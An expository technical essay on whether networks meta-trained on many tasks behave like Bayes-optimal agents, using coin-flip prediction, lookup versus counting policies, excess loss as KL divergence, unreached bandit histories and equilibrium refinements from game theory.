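# Agents that match Bayes-optimal behaviour only on their training tasks

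## Bayes-optimal agents and agents trained on many tasks

Machine learning researchers often train one system on many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones. In probability theory, the ideal for such adaptation is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a probability for each task it might be facing, updates those probabilities as evidence comes in, and gives the response with the best expected score. Under fairly general conditions, training on many tasks moves a system's responses towards this agent's. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that the resulting agents can "behave as if they possess a probabilistic model".

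An agent that acts as if it were Bayesian on every training task may not have a Bayesian agent's beliefs, because training scores only its responses. One system might choose the right responses by keeping track of the evidence, while another might store a separate response for every sequence of observations in training. Both would get the same training score, but they might respond differently to a sequence that never appeared in training.

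### A coin of unknown bias

A guessing game with coins can introduce the terms. In each round, an experimenter picks a coin whose chance of landing heads, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and flips it 20 times. The agent is never told θ, but states a probability of heads before each flip.

Each coin is a task, and a round of 20 flips is an episode. The task distribution describes how likely different tasks are to come up in training; here it is uniform over θ. The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. In this game, the record of heads and tails is enough, because the agent's guesses don't affect the coin. A policy is a rule that assigns a response to every history.

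Such predictions are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what then happened. If the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2, its loss is 1 bit whichever way the coin lands. If it gives heads a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.3 bits for tails. The Bayes-optimal agent for a given prior has the lowest expected loss when tasks are drawn from that prior. In this game, the prior is the uniform distribution over θ.

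After some flips, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which gives the probabilities of the different values of θ given the history. It multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed flips under that value, then rescales the results to sum to one. This can be done one flip at a time, using the posterior after each flip as the prior for the next (Chedid, 2026, *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*). With a uniform prior, the posterior after h heads and t tails is proportional to θ^h × (1 − θ)^t.

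To predict the next flip, the agent averages θ over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive: the probability of the next observation, averaged over tasks weighted by their posterior probability. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, give a short route to it. Under the uniform prior, a particular ordered sequence of n flips with h heads and t tails has probability h! × t! / (n + 1)!. Dividing the probability of the sequence with one more head by the probability of the sequence itself leaves

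(heads + 1) / (flips + 2).

Take heads, tails, heads. That sequence has probability 1/12, the same sequence followed by heads has probability 1/20, and the ratio is 3/5.

The formula is Laplace's rule of succession, which he used in the eighteenth century to estimate the probability of another sunrise after a long unbroken run of sunrises. Such runs show most clearly how the rule differs from the observed frequency. After ten heads in ten flips, the frequency is 1, while the rule gives 11/12. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) attributes the difference to the averaging, which accounts for the remaining uncertainty about θ and so helps explain why the Bayesian estimate stays below 1.

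Different priors give different predictions from the same flips. The table adds two more priors. The first, Beta(½, ½), favours strongly biased coins, and its prediction rule is (heads + ½)/(flips + 1). Under the second, θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability.

| Flips so far | Uniform prior | Beta(½, ½) prior | θ is 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Heads, tails, heads | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.680 |
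| Ten heads | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.800 |

If the prior includes only coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, a Bayesian agent never predicts heads with probability above 0.8, however many heads it sees. We therefore learn little from being told that a system "is Bayesian" unless we also know its prior.

None of these predictions depends on the order of the flips. For the uniform prior, the number of heads and the number of tails together form a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything needed for optimal prediction or action. The latest prediction alone is not enough, because it is 1/2 both before any flip and after one head and one tail, but one more head should raise it to 2/3 in the first case and 3/5 in the second. For the prior with two possible coins, the number of heads minus the number of tails is enough, because each head multiplies the odds in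 favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four.

Sufficient statistics can also show that a system is not choosing actions by sampling from a posterior. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) derives that a posterior sampler must assign the same action probabilities after any two histories that share the sufficient statistic.

The same terms apply to agents that act. In a two-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Unlike in the coin game, the agent's actions affect what it sees. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that an optimal policy needs to remember only the number of successes and failures for each lever.

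### Meta-training

Nobody has to write the rule of succession into an agent. Meta-training is the training of a system with memory over many tasks, so that it adapts to a new one with its weights fixed. The weights are the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, describe the standard loop, which for the coin game comes to this:

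1. Draw a coin from the task distribution.
2. Flip it 20 times and let the network predict each flip from the ones before.
3. Adjust the weights a little so as to lower the log loss on that episode.
4. Repeat with new coins until the loss stops falling, then freeze the weights.

From then on only the network's memory changes during an episode, and the experimenter clears it before the next.

The loss depends on the flips and never on θ, so the network has no way to learn which coin it faces except through the flips. Consider all the training episodes that begin heads, tails, heads. They come from many different coins, more of them biased towards heads than towards tails, and in the long run three in five continue with heads. Adjusting the weights to predict the next flip therefore pulls the response to this history towards 3/5, although no step of the loop computes a posterior. Ortega and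 colleagues describe the training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule. (A short proof shows that the Bayesian predictor minimises the expected log loss.)

Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory cannot in general approach the Bayesian one, however flexible it is otherwise, because the posterior depends on the history. In the coin game, the best prediction without access to earlier flips is 1/2 every time, which gives a log loss of 20 bits per episode. The rule of succession, which uses those flips, has an average log loss of about 16.1 bits, compared with about 14.4 for a predictor that knew θ from the start.

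According to Genewein and colleagues, a real network reaches the Bayesian figure only if some setting of its weights represents the Bayesian solution and training finds that setting. Both conditions seem easy to meet for coins. Feder and Urbanke trained two small transformers, networks of the type behind current language models, one on coins with θ equal to 0.2 or 0.8 and one on uniformly distributed coins. They tested both models on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the loss of the model with the narrower training was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The gap between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so the task distribution had acted as the prior and given almost exactly the same advantage.

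### Two ways to store the same predictions

Systems with very different designs can score well in the coin game, so a good score is not enough to tell how a system makes its predictions. One such design is a lookup policy, which stores a response for each possible history and computes nothing about the task. There is one possible history before the first flip (the empty one), two before the second, four before the third, and 2^19 before the twentieth, so the table needs 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19 = 1,048,575 entries.

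An agent that keeps only a count of heads and a count of tails has far fewer cases to handle. After k flips the number of heads can take k + 1 values, so over the 20 predictions the agent can be in 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 20 = 210 different states. Each flip adds one to a count, and each prediction takes one division. Doubling the episode to 40 flips would raise the number of states to 820 and the number of table entries to about 1.1 trillion. Ortega and colleagues state that when no two histories can share a response, the number of cases to learn grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

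If the table is filled in correctly, it gives the same predictions as the counting agent. Like the table, the counting agent doesn't integrate over θ during play, though its two numbers determine the whole posterior. The designs differ in which sequences they treat as the same situation. The counting agent ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, so it responds the same way to both. The table has a separate entry for each sequence, and although these entries hold the same number, changing one wouldn't change the other. Philosophers have long disputed whether this difference has anything to do with belief.

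A table with a separate entry for every history would also be hard to fill by training. Ortega and colleagues trained their coin predictor on 1,000 batches of 100 episodes, each ten flips long. With the same 100,000 episodes at twenty flips each, more than four fifths of the table's 524,288 entries for the last flip would never be visited, because each episode passes through only one of them. Coverage would also be uneven. Coins close to θ = 1 are as common as any others, so a run of 19 heads opens one episode in 20, while a particular sequence of nine heads and ten tails opens about one in 1.85 million. The counting agent has only 20 states at that point, and training would visit each about 5,000 times. A trained network that predicts well on histories absent from its training must therefore use something that carries over from one history to another, which may or may not be a pair of counts.

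### Three claims of equivalence

The statement that a trained system is "equivalent to a Bayes-optimal agent" can mean three different things. Each meaning compares the system with a reference agent, which is a particular Bayes-optimal agent with a stated prior.

The weakest claim is that an agent trained on many tasks and a Bayes-optimal agent give the same outputs on training histories, those with positive probability in training. Even this requires more than equal scores. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes pairs of networks that had been trained differently and reached the same overall accuracy, but whose predictions still differed on about 3 per cent of examples. Log loss is stricter than accuracy because only the Bayesian predictor attains the exact minimum, but real training stops short of it. For agents that act, the claim must also be weaker,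 because a bandit problem can have several optimal policies. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compared the rewards that agents collected rather than their individual choices.

A stronger claim is that the outputs agree on all histories. A predictor that follows the rule of succession for 20 flips and always answers 1/2 after that is perfect on the training episodes. But if the first 20 flips are heads, it gives heads a probability of 1/2 on flip 21, while the reference agent gives 21/22. Ortega and colleagues warn that on such histories a network's accuracy depends on how well it generalises to combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training. The reference agent's own output is also undefined on some histories. If every training coin has two heads or two tails, a head followed by a tail has probability zero, and Bayes' rule requires division by zero. The outputs can't be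 compared on that history until someone specifies what the reference agent would do.

The remaining claim is that the two systems' computations go through corresponding internal steps. Mikulik and colleagues make this precise by treating both systems as state machines, which move from state to state as inputs arrive and give an output at each step. Machine A simulates machine B if a map from B's states to A's states preserves transitions and outputs. The counting agent simulates the lookup table, because each history maps to its counts of heads and tails. The table does not simulate the counting agent, because the state "one head, one tail" would have to map to both the heads-tails entry and the tails-heads entry, and a map assigns only one entry to each state. Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent only when each simulates the other.

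For the coin, one direction of the simulation follows from behaviour. If a deterministic system obeys the rule of succession on histories of every length, two histories with different counts must lead it to different states, since otherwise some continuation would make one of its predictions wrong. Its states therefore map onto the counts, and the counting agent simulates it. Only the reverse direction distinguishes it from a table. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that trained networks often fail in that direction, keeping heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads apart, because training doesn't require them to merge the two. Feder and Urbanke are similarly careful about their transformers, writing that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

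A finding of shared computation may not hold on all histories. Nobody can check every path through a large network, so Mikulik and colleagues sampled input sequences and used them to fit the map between the two sets of states. A map that fits well on 20-flip episodes is evidence about episodes of that length, but the network's memory may still drift away from the counts by flip 60.

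## What optimal training loss fixes and what it leaves open

Some sequences appear far more often than others in meta-training, and some never appear. A low training loss therefore constrains a network to match its reference agent more closely after some histories than after others. The proof that the Bayesian predictor minimises the expected log loss also shows how strong this constraint is at each history.

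### Excess loss as a divergence

Write ξ(x) for the probability that training produces the whole sequence x. Training first draws a coin θ with probability P(θ) and then flips it, so

ξ(x) = Σ P(θ) × P(x | θ),

where the sum runs over the training coins. (An integral replaces the sum when θ can be any number from 0 to 1.) This distribution is the training mixture, and its conditional probabilities are the reference agent's predictions. The chance of heads after a history h is ξ(h, heads) / ξ(h), the same ratio that gave 3/5 after heads, tails, heads.

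A network also gives a probability to every sequence. Multiplying together the probabilities it gave to the successive flips yields π(x), and its log loss over the episode is −log π(x). Natural logarithms are more convenient here than base-2 ones. They give the loss in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The excess loss, d, is the network's expected loss minus the reference agent's:

d = Σ ξ(x) × ln( ξ(x) / π(x) ).

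This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from ξ, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z = 1. Setting z = π(x)/ξ(x) and summing over the sequences that training can produce gives

−d = Σ ξ(x) × ln( π(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ Σ ( π(x) − ξ(x) ) ≤ 0.

The last step holds because ξ sums to one over those sequences and π sums to at most one. If d is zero, π(x) must equal ξ(x) on all of them. That leaves no probability under π for any other sequence, so the two distributions are identical. Ortega and colleagues derived the Bayesian mixture as the minimiser in 2019. Genewein and colleagues restated the result in 2023 in the form used here, where the excess loss equals the divergence and is zero only if the predictor equals the mixture.

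The raw loss doesn't fall to zero, because even the reference agent can't predict random flips perfectly. To find the excess loss, an experimenter has to subtract the reference agent's loss from the raw loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) uses the corresponding identity for squared error, which splits the expected error into a "Bayes gap", the average squared distance between the network's prediction and the Bayesian one, and a "posterior variance", which is the same for every network. Better training can reduce only the Bayes gap, while the posterior variance shrinks only when the network sees more examples of the task at hand.

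### Realizability and convergence

The proof locates the minimum but doesn't guarantee that a network reaches it. That requires two conditions, which Genewein and colleagues call realizability (some setting of the weights gives the Bayesian predictions) and convergence (training finds that setting).

Realizability can fail for reasons other than the network's size. Wakayama and Suzuki analyse a simplified transformer that turns each example into a list of features, averages those lists over the examples so far and predicts from the average. Given only coin flips, such a network would receive the fraction of heads but not the number of flips, unless that number were supplied separately. However long it trained, it would make the same prediction after one head as after ten in a row, whereas the rule of succession gives 2/3 and 11/12.

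Training may not reach the optimal weights even when they exist, because an optimizer changes the weights in small steps and may stop somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimiser. They write that whether it comes close depends on the kinds of function the network learns easily, the smoothness of the loss, the optimizer, the memory capacity and the complexity of the tasks.

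Theorists have handled the shortfall from optimal training loss in different ways. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) points out that several earlier analyses assumed an arbitrarily precise pretrained model. It adds a term for the error left because a transformer can't represent the target exactly, and proves that for one-dimensional inputs this error falls exponentially with the number of layers. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) instead assumes that the trained model matches its training distribution up to some positive error, and works out what follows for predictions within an episode.

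Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the Bayes gap shows how the sources of error pull against each other. Apart from logarithmic factors, a network with m learned features, trained on N sequences of p examples each, has a gap of at most the order of

m^(−2α/D) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where D is the dimension of one example together with its label, and α measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the examples. The first term is about realizability. It shrinks as the network gains features. The other two come from training on a finite sample, and one of them grows with m, so a larger network needs more data to benefit from its size. (The bound applies to the weights with the lowest loss on the sample, so it still takes for granted that the optimizer finds them.)

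For a real network, then, d is small but positive. It is also an average over everything that training might produce, so it can be small even when some errors are large.

### The contribution of each history

Because π(x) and ξ(x) are both products of one prediction per flip, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per flip. Grouping these terms by the history that came before the flip gives

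d = Σ ξ(h) × e(h),

where the sum runs over all histories h that can precede a flip, including the empty one. Here ξ(h) is the probability that a training episode begins with h, and e(h) is the error at h. The error is again a KL divergence, this time between the two predictions for the next flip alone:

e(h) = Σ ξ(y | h) × ln( ξ(y | h) / π(y | h) ), with y either heads or tails.

If ξ(h) = 0, the history h drops out of the sum, so the network can make any prediction after h without changing d. This is consistent with the proof that d = 0 makes the two distributions identical, because that proof concerns the probabilities of whole sequences. When π gives a history probability zero, the prediction after it is multiplied by zero. Two predictors can therefore agree on the probability of every sequence and still give opposite predictions after a history with probability zero.

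For the other histories there is a limit. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can be larger than the total, and

e(h) ≤ d / ξ(h).

If half of all episodes begin with a given history, the error on that history is at most twice the excess loss. This limit is higher for rarer histories.

### Two training coins

Suppose half the training coins land heads with probability 0.25 and half with probability 0.75, and each episode has 21 flips, so the network makes its last prediction after 20. Either coin produces any particular sequence of 20 flips with ten heads and ten tails with probability 0.25^10 × 0.75^10, which is about 5.4 × 10^−8, or about one episode in 18.6 million.

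Suppose the network has an excess loss of 0.001 nats per episode, which is very good. Dividing this by the probability of the sequence gives an upper limit of about 18,600 nats on the error after that sequence. The reference agent predicts heads with probability 1/2 at that point. A network that gave heads a probability of 0.99 would have an error of 1.6 nats, and one that gave it 0.999999999 would have an error of 9.7 nats. Both are far below the limit, so it rules out practically nothing. Predicting 0.99 after this one sequence adds less than a ten-millionth of a nat to the excess loss.

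About 1% of episodes begin with one of the 184,756 balanced sequences. If the excess loss is 0.001, the average error after these sequences, weighted by probability, can be at most about 0.001 / 0.0099, or 0.1 nats. A network that made the same prediction after all of them would therefore have to predict between about 0.29 and 0.71. But the error need not be spread evenly. A network could predict 0.99 after about 11,500 of these sequences, match the reference agent exactly after every other history, and still have an excess loss of 0.001.

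### New tasks, rare histories and impossible histories

People use the phrase "outside the training distribution" for situations on which the training loss bears quite differently.

The first is a new task, such as a fair coin given to the network trained on the 0.25 and 0.75 coins. A fair coin had probability zero in training, so it lies outside the support of the task distribution. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use the same criterion in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, counting a task as inside the training distribution only if its parameter had positive prior probability. Yet every sequence that a fair coin can produce also had positive probability in training, since either training coin can land on either side.

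In this case the training loss still limits how far the network can deviate from the reference agent. Fair coins produce some histories more often than the training coins do, and over the first 20 flips the largest ratio is (4/3)^10, or about 17.8, for the balanced sequences. The network's total error over a fair-coin episode can therefore average at most 0.018 nats, which is 17.8 times its excess loss in training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical work on language model pretraining, mentions the same kind of adjustment, in which the guarantees need an extra coefficient if the prompts change after training. This coefficient can grow quickly. For the coins it is (4/3)^50, about 1.8 million, after 100 flips, and the resulting limit of some 1,800 nats is too loose to be useful.

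Even on the training tasks, a history may also be possible but too rare for training to have sampled it. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks on 256,000 sequences of coin flips. In that many episodes drawn from the 0.25 and 0.75 coins, about 2,500 would begin with ten heads and ten tails in some order, leaving more than 180,000 of the possible orders unseen. The expected loss includes a term for each unseen order, but the optimizer uses the loss on the sampled episodes, which does not. Ortega and colleagues therefore claim a match only "for the most probable" sequences. The reference agent's prediction is still defined after the rare sequences, so one can at least measure the network's error, and more sampling would eventually reach them.

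Some histories are impossible under every training task. When every training coin has two heads or two tails, for example, no amount of training produces a head followed by a tail, and the reference agent's prediction after that history is undefined. Ortega and colleagues set this difficulty aside in a footnote by requiring each task to specify a probability for the next observation after any past. Under that requirement, the next flip after a head and a tail is still heads for the two-headed coin and tails for the two-tailed coin, but the requirement doesn't determine how much weight to give each coin. Genewein and colleagues (2023) define conditional probabilities only where the past has positive probability.

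One might hope to fill the gap by treating the coins as very slightly imperfect, but the answer then depends on the imperfection. Let the first coin land tails with a tiny probability ε and the second land heads with the same probability. After heads, tails the two are equally likely, and the prediction is 1/2. Now let the second coin land heads with probability ε² instead. The first coin explains the history far better, and the prediction approaches 1 as ε shrinks. Make the first coin the more nearly perfect one, and the prediction approaches 0. All three priors turn into the original one in the limit. A network trained on the original coins will nevertheless output some number after heads, tails, and neither the loss nor the reference agent provides anything to compare it with. (For an agent that acts, its own choices rule out further histories.)

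### Agreeing with the reference agent and predicting well

The reference agent always has a prediction for the fair coin, but it is often a bad one. With training coins of 0.25 and 0.75, each extra head triples the odds in favour of the 0.75 coin. When heads lead by two, the odds are nine to one, and the agent predicts heads with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, although the true probability is 0.5. It makes the same prediction after two heads as after 101 heads and 99 tails, when almost anyone would suspect that the coin is fair. The agent can't infer this because its prior gives fair coins zero probability.

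More flips do not help. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) examines a nearly identical case, in which the real coin is fair but the model allows only coins of 0.2 and 0.8. It finds a considerable probability that the posterior nearly rules out one of the two, which would strongly convince a naive Bayesian that the other was better, although both are equally bad. With coins of 0.25 and 0.75, either heads or tails leads by six or more after 100 fair flips in about 62% of cases, and the agent then favours one wrong coin over the other by at least 729 to 1.

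*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, when the true distribution lies outside the prior's support, the posterior concentrates near the point in the support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. If the real coin is 0.6, that point is the 0.75 candidate, so the agent ends up predicting 0.75 with great confidence and stays wrong by 0.15. It gets there more slowly than it would with a real 0.75 coin, because each flip of the 0.6 coin moves the log odds only two fifths as much on average.

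A Bayes-optimal predictor can learn a coin whose exact bias had prior probability zero, as long as the prior covers biases arbitrarily close to it. Under the uniform prior, every exact bias has probability zero, including 0.5, yet the rule of succession still converges on 0.5 for a fair coin. Genewein and colleagues (2025) allow for this by counting a task as "substantially" novel only if it requires behaviour unlike that of every predictor in the mixture. A coin that never came up in training on uniformly distributed coins doesn't meet that condition, but a fair coin does if the training coins all had biases of 0.25 or 0.75.

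The table compares three predictors over 100 flips. The middle column shows how much each predictor's average loss on the training coins exceeds the reference agent's. The last column shows how much its average loss on a fair coin exceeds that of a predictor that always gives heads probability 1/2. Both columns are in nats.

| Predictor | Training coins (0.25 or 0.75) | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 0 | 10.6 |
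| Rule of succession | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Always 1/2 | 12.4 | 0 |

A network that agreed perfectly with the reference agent on the fair coin would lose 10.6 nats there, and it could do better only by disagreeing. The same result can therefore count as a success when judged by agreement and a failure when judged by loss, or the reverse. Agreement, even on predictions that turn out badly, is the relevant measure for testing whether the network carries its training prior into a new situation, while loss matters to someone who plans to use the network on fair coins. A low loss on the fair coin is weak evidence of Bayesian updating, since a predictor that ignores all the flips can attain the minimum.

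The mismatch also makes it hard to steer a Bayesian predictor towards a task outside its support. Wenliang and colleagues took a Bayesian predictor for two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7, and searched exhaustively for the opening flips that would make it best at predicting a coin with a heads probability of 0.6. The proportion of heads in the best openings seemed unrelated to 0.6. The predictor can reach 0.6 only by mixing its two candidates, with a weight of 0.8 on the 0.7 coin. An opening therefore has to work by adjusting that weight, and a typical sample of flips from the new coin may not adjust it well.

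### How architecture and optimizer settle the rest

A trained network makes a prediction after every history it can read, including histories for which the training loss does not constrain the prediction. In those cases, the architecture and the optimizer determine the prediction.

The simplest case is a lookup table that training fills in one entry at a time. An entry for a sequence that never appears in training keeps its starting value. If all entries start at 1/2, the table happens to be right after an unseen balanced sequence but is wrong after an unseen sequence of 11 heads and 9 tails, where the reference agent gives 0.7. Starting every entry at 0.9 would change both answers without changing the loss on the sampled episodes.

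A network uses the same weights to predict from many histories, so adjusting them on one history changes its output on others. How much this helps depends on which histories the network treats alike. In the earlier example, with an excess loss of 0.001 nats and balanced sequences of 20 flips, the limit on a table's error after any one sequence was about 18,600 nats. If the architecture instead ignores the order of the flips, as averaging over examples does, all 184,756 sequences lead to the same prediction. The limit of 0.1 nats on their average error then applies to each sequence, including those not seen in training.

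A memory that held only the lead of heads over tails would do better still. It would be in the same state after every balanced history of any length, including the empty history that starts every episode. The limit would then drop to about 0.0005 nats, and the prediction would have to lie between 0.48 and 0.52. With the same training loss, the table could therefore give almost any answer, while this memory could be only slightly wrong.

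Standard networks have no such guarantee. Wenliang and colleagues think common architectures are unlikely to give identical predictions when the flips are reordered. Ortega and colleagues note that training from different starting weights can produce different state machines. Whether an unseen sequence ends up with the right neighbours may therefore vary between training runs.

Smoothness assumptions can also limit how much the Bayes gap changes on new inputs. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that if the inputs change while the task distribution and the noise stay the same, the gap changes by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new distributions of examples. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant depends on how quickly the Bayesian prediction and the network's prediction can each change between nearby inputs.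 A bound like this can extend to inputs that training never produced, but it depends on smoothness that has been assumed or enforced, and the training loss alone would not provide it.

The influence of architecture is easiest to see with inputs that are not observations. Genewein and colleagues (2025) took a transformer and an LSTM (a network with a recurrent memory), both trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, and placed a prefix of six vectors before the flips. They tuned these vectors, which corresponded to neither heads nor tails, to make each network predict a coin of bias 0.2 as well as possible. Both networks predicted optimally after the tuned prefix, which no sequence of six real flips achieved. The reference agent has no posterior after such vectors, and Genewein and colleagues describe their effect as outside the Bayesian theory.

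They then repeated the tuning on untrained networks with random weights. The prefix brought the transformer close to optimal prediction, at least up to the sequence length used for tuning, but had very little effect on the LSTM, although the two had behaved very similarly after training on coins. Because these networks were untrained, the difference must have come from their architectures.

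## Histories that the agent's own actions never produce

In the coin game, the agent's predictions don't affect the flips, so every flip tests the prediction before it. An agent that acts gets feedback only on the actions it takes. If it never pulls one of two levers, it never sees that lever's reward, and training never scores what it would do after seeing it. A history is unreached if the agent's own policy never produces it in the training environments. Such a history would occur if the agent acted differently, whereas coins with two identical sides can never produce a head followed by a tail.

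### Optimality from the start and at every history

For example, an agent might play a two-armed bandit with ten pulls per episode. Arm A gives one point with probability 0.6, and the agent can read that number on the machine. Arm B gives one point with probability 0.2 in half the episodes and 0.4 in the other half, and nothing on the machine shows which. Since A is better in both cases, always choosing A is optimal and earns 6 points per episode on average.

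Another policy also chooses A from the first pull, but it would stay on B for the rest of the episode if its history ever contained a pull of B. It never pulls B on its own, so it also earns 6 points. The two policies behave differently only if an experimenter forces the first pull to be B. Over the remaining nine pulls, "always A" then earns an average of 5.4 points and the other policy earns 2.7.

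A short formula shows why the return misses this. Let g(h) be the expected return that a policy's choice at history h gives up compared with the best choice there, if play is optimal from then on. The total that a policy π loses compared with the best policy is

loss(π) = Σ P^π(h) × g(h),

where P^π(h) is the probability that π produces h in a training episode. The excess log loss in the coin game was a similar sum, with each error weighted by ξ(h), the probability of the history. But ξ(h) depended only on the coins, while P^π(h) also depends on the policy. A policy can therefore remove a mistake from the sum by never reaching the history where it would make it. The policy that stays on B would give up between 0.2 and 0.4 points at each later pull, but these losses have weight zero. A loss of zero does imply that no unreached history was worth reaching. It implies nothing about what the policy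 would do there.

Dynamic programming covers those histories too. It works backwards from the last pull and finds the best action for every belief the agent might then hold. Let b be the probability that B is the 0.4 arm, so b starts at 1/2. With one pull left, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.2 + 0.2b. With more pulls left, each arm is worth its expected payoff now plus the expected value of the belief that follows. *The Uniqueness of Agent Beliefs in Meta and Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* points out that this method needs a known model of the environment. It contrasts the method with policy gradient, which trains a policy directly on its return, using the histories that the current policy generates.

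Formal definitions of an optimal policy usually require it to act optimally after every history, including those its own actions never produce. In 2019, Ortega and colleagues defined it as one that maximises expected reward after any past, although the episodes in their training scheme come from the agent's own policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, likewise require the best value at all histories. They also give a lemma showing that if two policies agree for k steps on the histories that the first one produces, their values from the start differ by at most the share of total reward weight that falls after step k. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, agreement for 50 steps leaves a difference of at most about half a percent of the maximum, whatever either policy would do on other histories.

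### An optimal policy that tracks nothing about B

"Always A" also meets the stronger requirement. B is never worth more than 0.4, so dynamic programming selects A for every value of b and therefore at every history. Yet the policy doesn't need the value of b or any memory of earlier pulls, because evidence about B is useless as long as A yields 0.6.

Suppose the experimenter forces one pull of B and later, when one pull is left, changes the number on the machine to 0.3. If the forced pull paid, b has risen to 2/3 and B is worth 0.333. If it did not, b has fallen to 3/7 and B is worth 0.286. The best choice is B after a win and A after a loss. This is a transfer test, which changes the prior, the evidence or the payoff after training to see whether the agent gives the Bayesian response without further learning.

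| | Bayesian agent | Always A | Stays on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the start, A at 0.6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Points in nine pulls after a forced pull of B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Last pull with A at 0.3, after B paid | B | A | B |
| Last pull with A at 0.3, after B did not pay | A | A | B |
| Expected points from that last pull | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Average payoff barely distinguishes the policies, because tracking B earns only 0.01 points more. Their choices after wins and after losses distinguish them much better.

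An agent could also fail this test because it doesn't use the number on the machine, which never changed in training. Setting A to 0.1 checks for this, because B is then better whatever happened earlier. If the agent still pulls A, it isn't responding to the number, and its choices at 0.3 are no evidence about whether it tracks B.

Rewards also determine which histories are unreached. If A had given 0.3 points per pull throughout training and each episode had two pulls, starting with A would earn 0.60 points in total. Starting with B would earn 0.61 on average, because the agent could stay on B after a win and switch to A after a loss. The optimal policy would then start with B, and training would score how the agent responded to the result.

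### Unreached positions in game theory

Game theorists encountered this problem decades ago, because a player's strategy includes plans for positions that play may never reach. Suppose Ann can end a game at once, which gives her £1 and Bob £3, or pass the move to Bob, who can then split £4 equally or destroy it. If Bob plans to destroy the money, Ann's best move is to end the game, and his plan costs him nothing because he never carries it out. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if Ann passed, destroying the money would cost Bob the £2 he would get by splitting it.

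In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) addressed plans of this kind. His earlier definition of a perfect equilibrium excluded them in unreached subgames, the parts of a game that can be treated as games in their own right, but it left other difficulties with unreached positions. His stricter definition supposes that players sometimes make mistakes, so that every possible move has at least a small probability, and considers what happens as the mistakes become rarer. If Ann passes by mistake in one game out of 100, Bob's plan costs him an average of 2p a game, which is enough to rule it out. Similarly, if the first pull in the bandit lands on B by mistake in 1% of episodes, the policy that stays on B loses an average of 0.027 points per episode, and its return from the start is no longer optimal.

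Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game. The solution therefore has to specify what each player believes about the play so far, even at positions that the equilibrium never reaches. Bayes' rule can't provide beliefs at those positions, because the players' strategies reach them with probability zero. As the game theorist Milchtaich explains, the standard remedy is to make the beliefs part of the solution.

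Suppose Ann can pass left or right, and Bob sees only that she passed. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) describes how a sequential equilibrium assigns Bob a belief about which way she went. One takes strategies that give every move some probability, applies Bayes' rule, and lets the strategies approach the equilibrium. As with the slightly imperfect two-sided coins, Bob's belief depends on which mistake is rarer. He ends up certain that Ann went left if mistaken passes to the right vanish faster than mistaken passes to the left, and certain that she went right if they vanish more slowly.

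A forced pull of B creates no such ambiguity. The posterior for B depends only on how likely each possible B is to give a reward, and that probability is the same whatever the reason for the pull. The reference agent therefore has a definite belief at this unreached history, and the experimenter can compare a trained agent's choice with the choice that belief implies.

Repeated play may not correct a player's false beliefs about positions that are never reached. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) studies situations in which each player responds optimally to beliefs that are correct along the path of play but may be false elsewhere. For example, Ann can end a game or pass to Bob, who would split the money, but she believes he would destroy it. She ends the game every time, so she never sees evidence against her belief, even though passing would double her payoff. Fudenberg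 and Levine compare such cases to bandit problems, in which a learner can keep choosing one arm because it has too little evidence about another.

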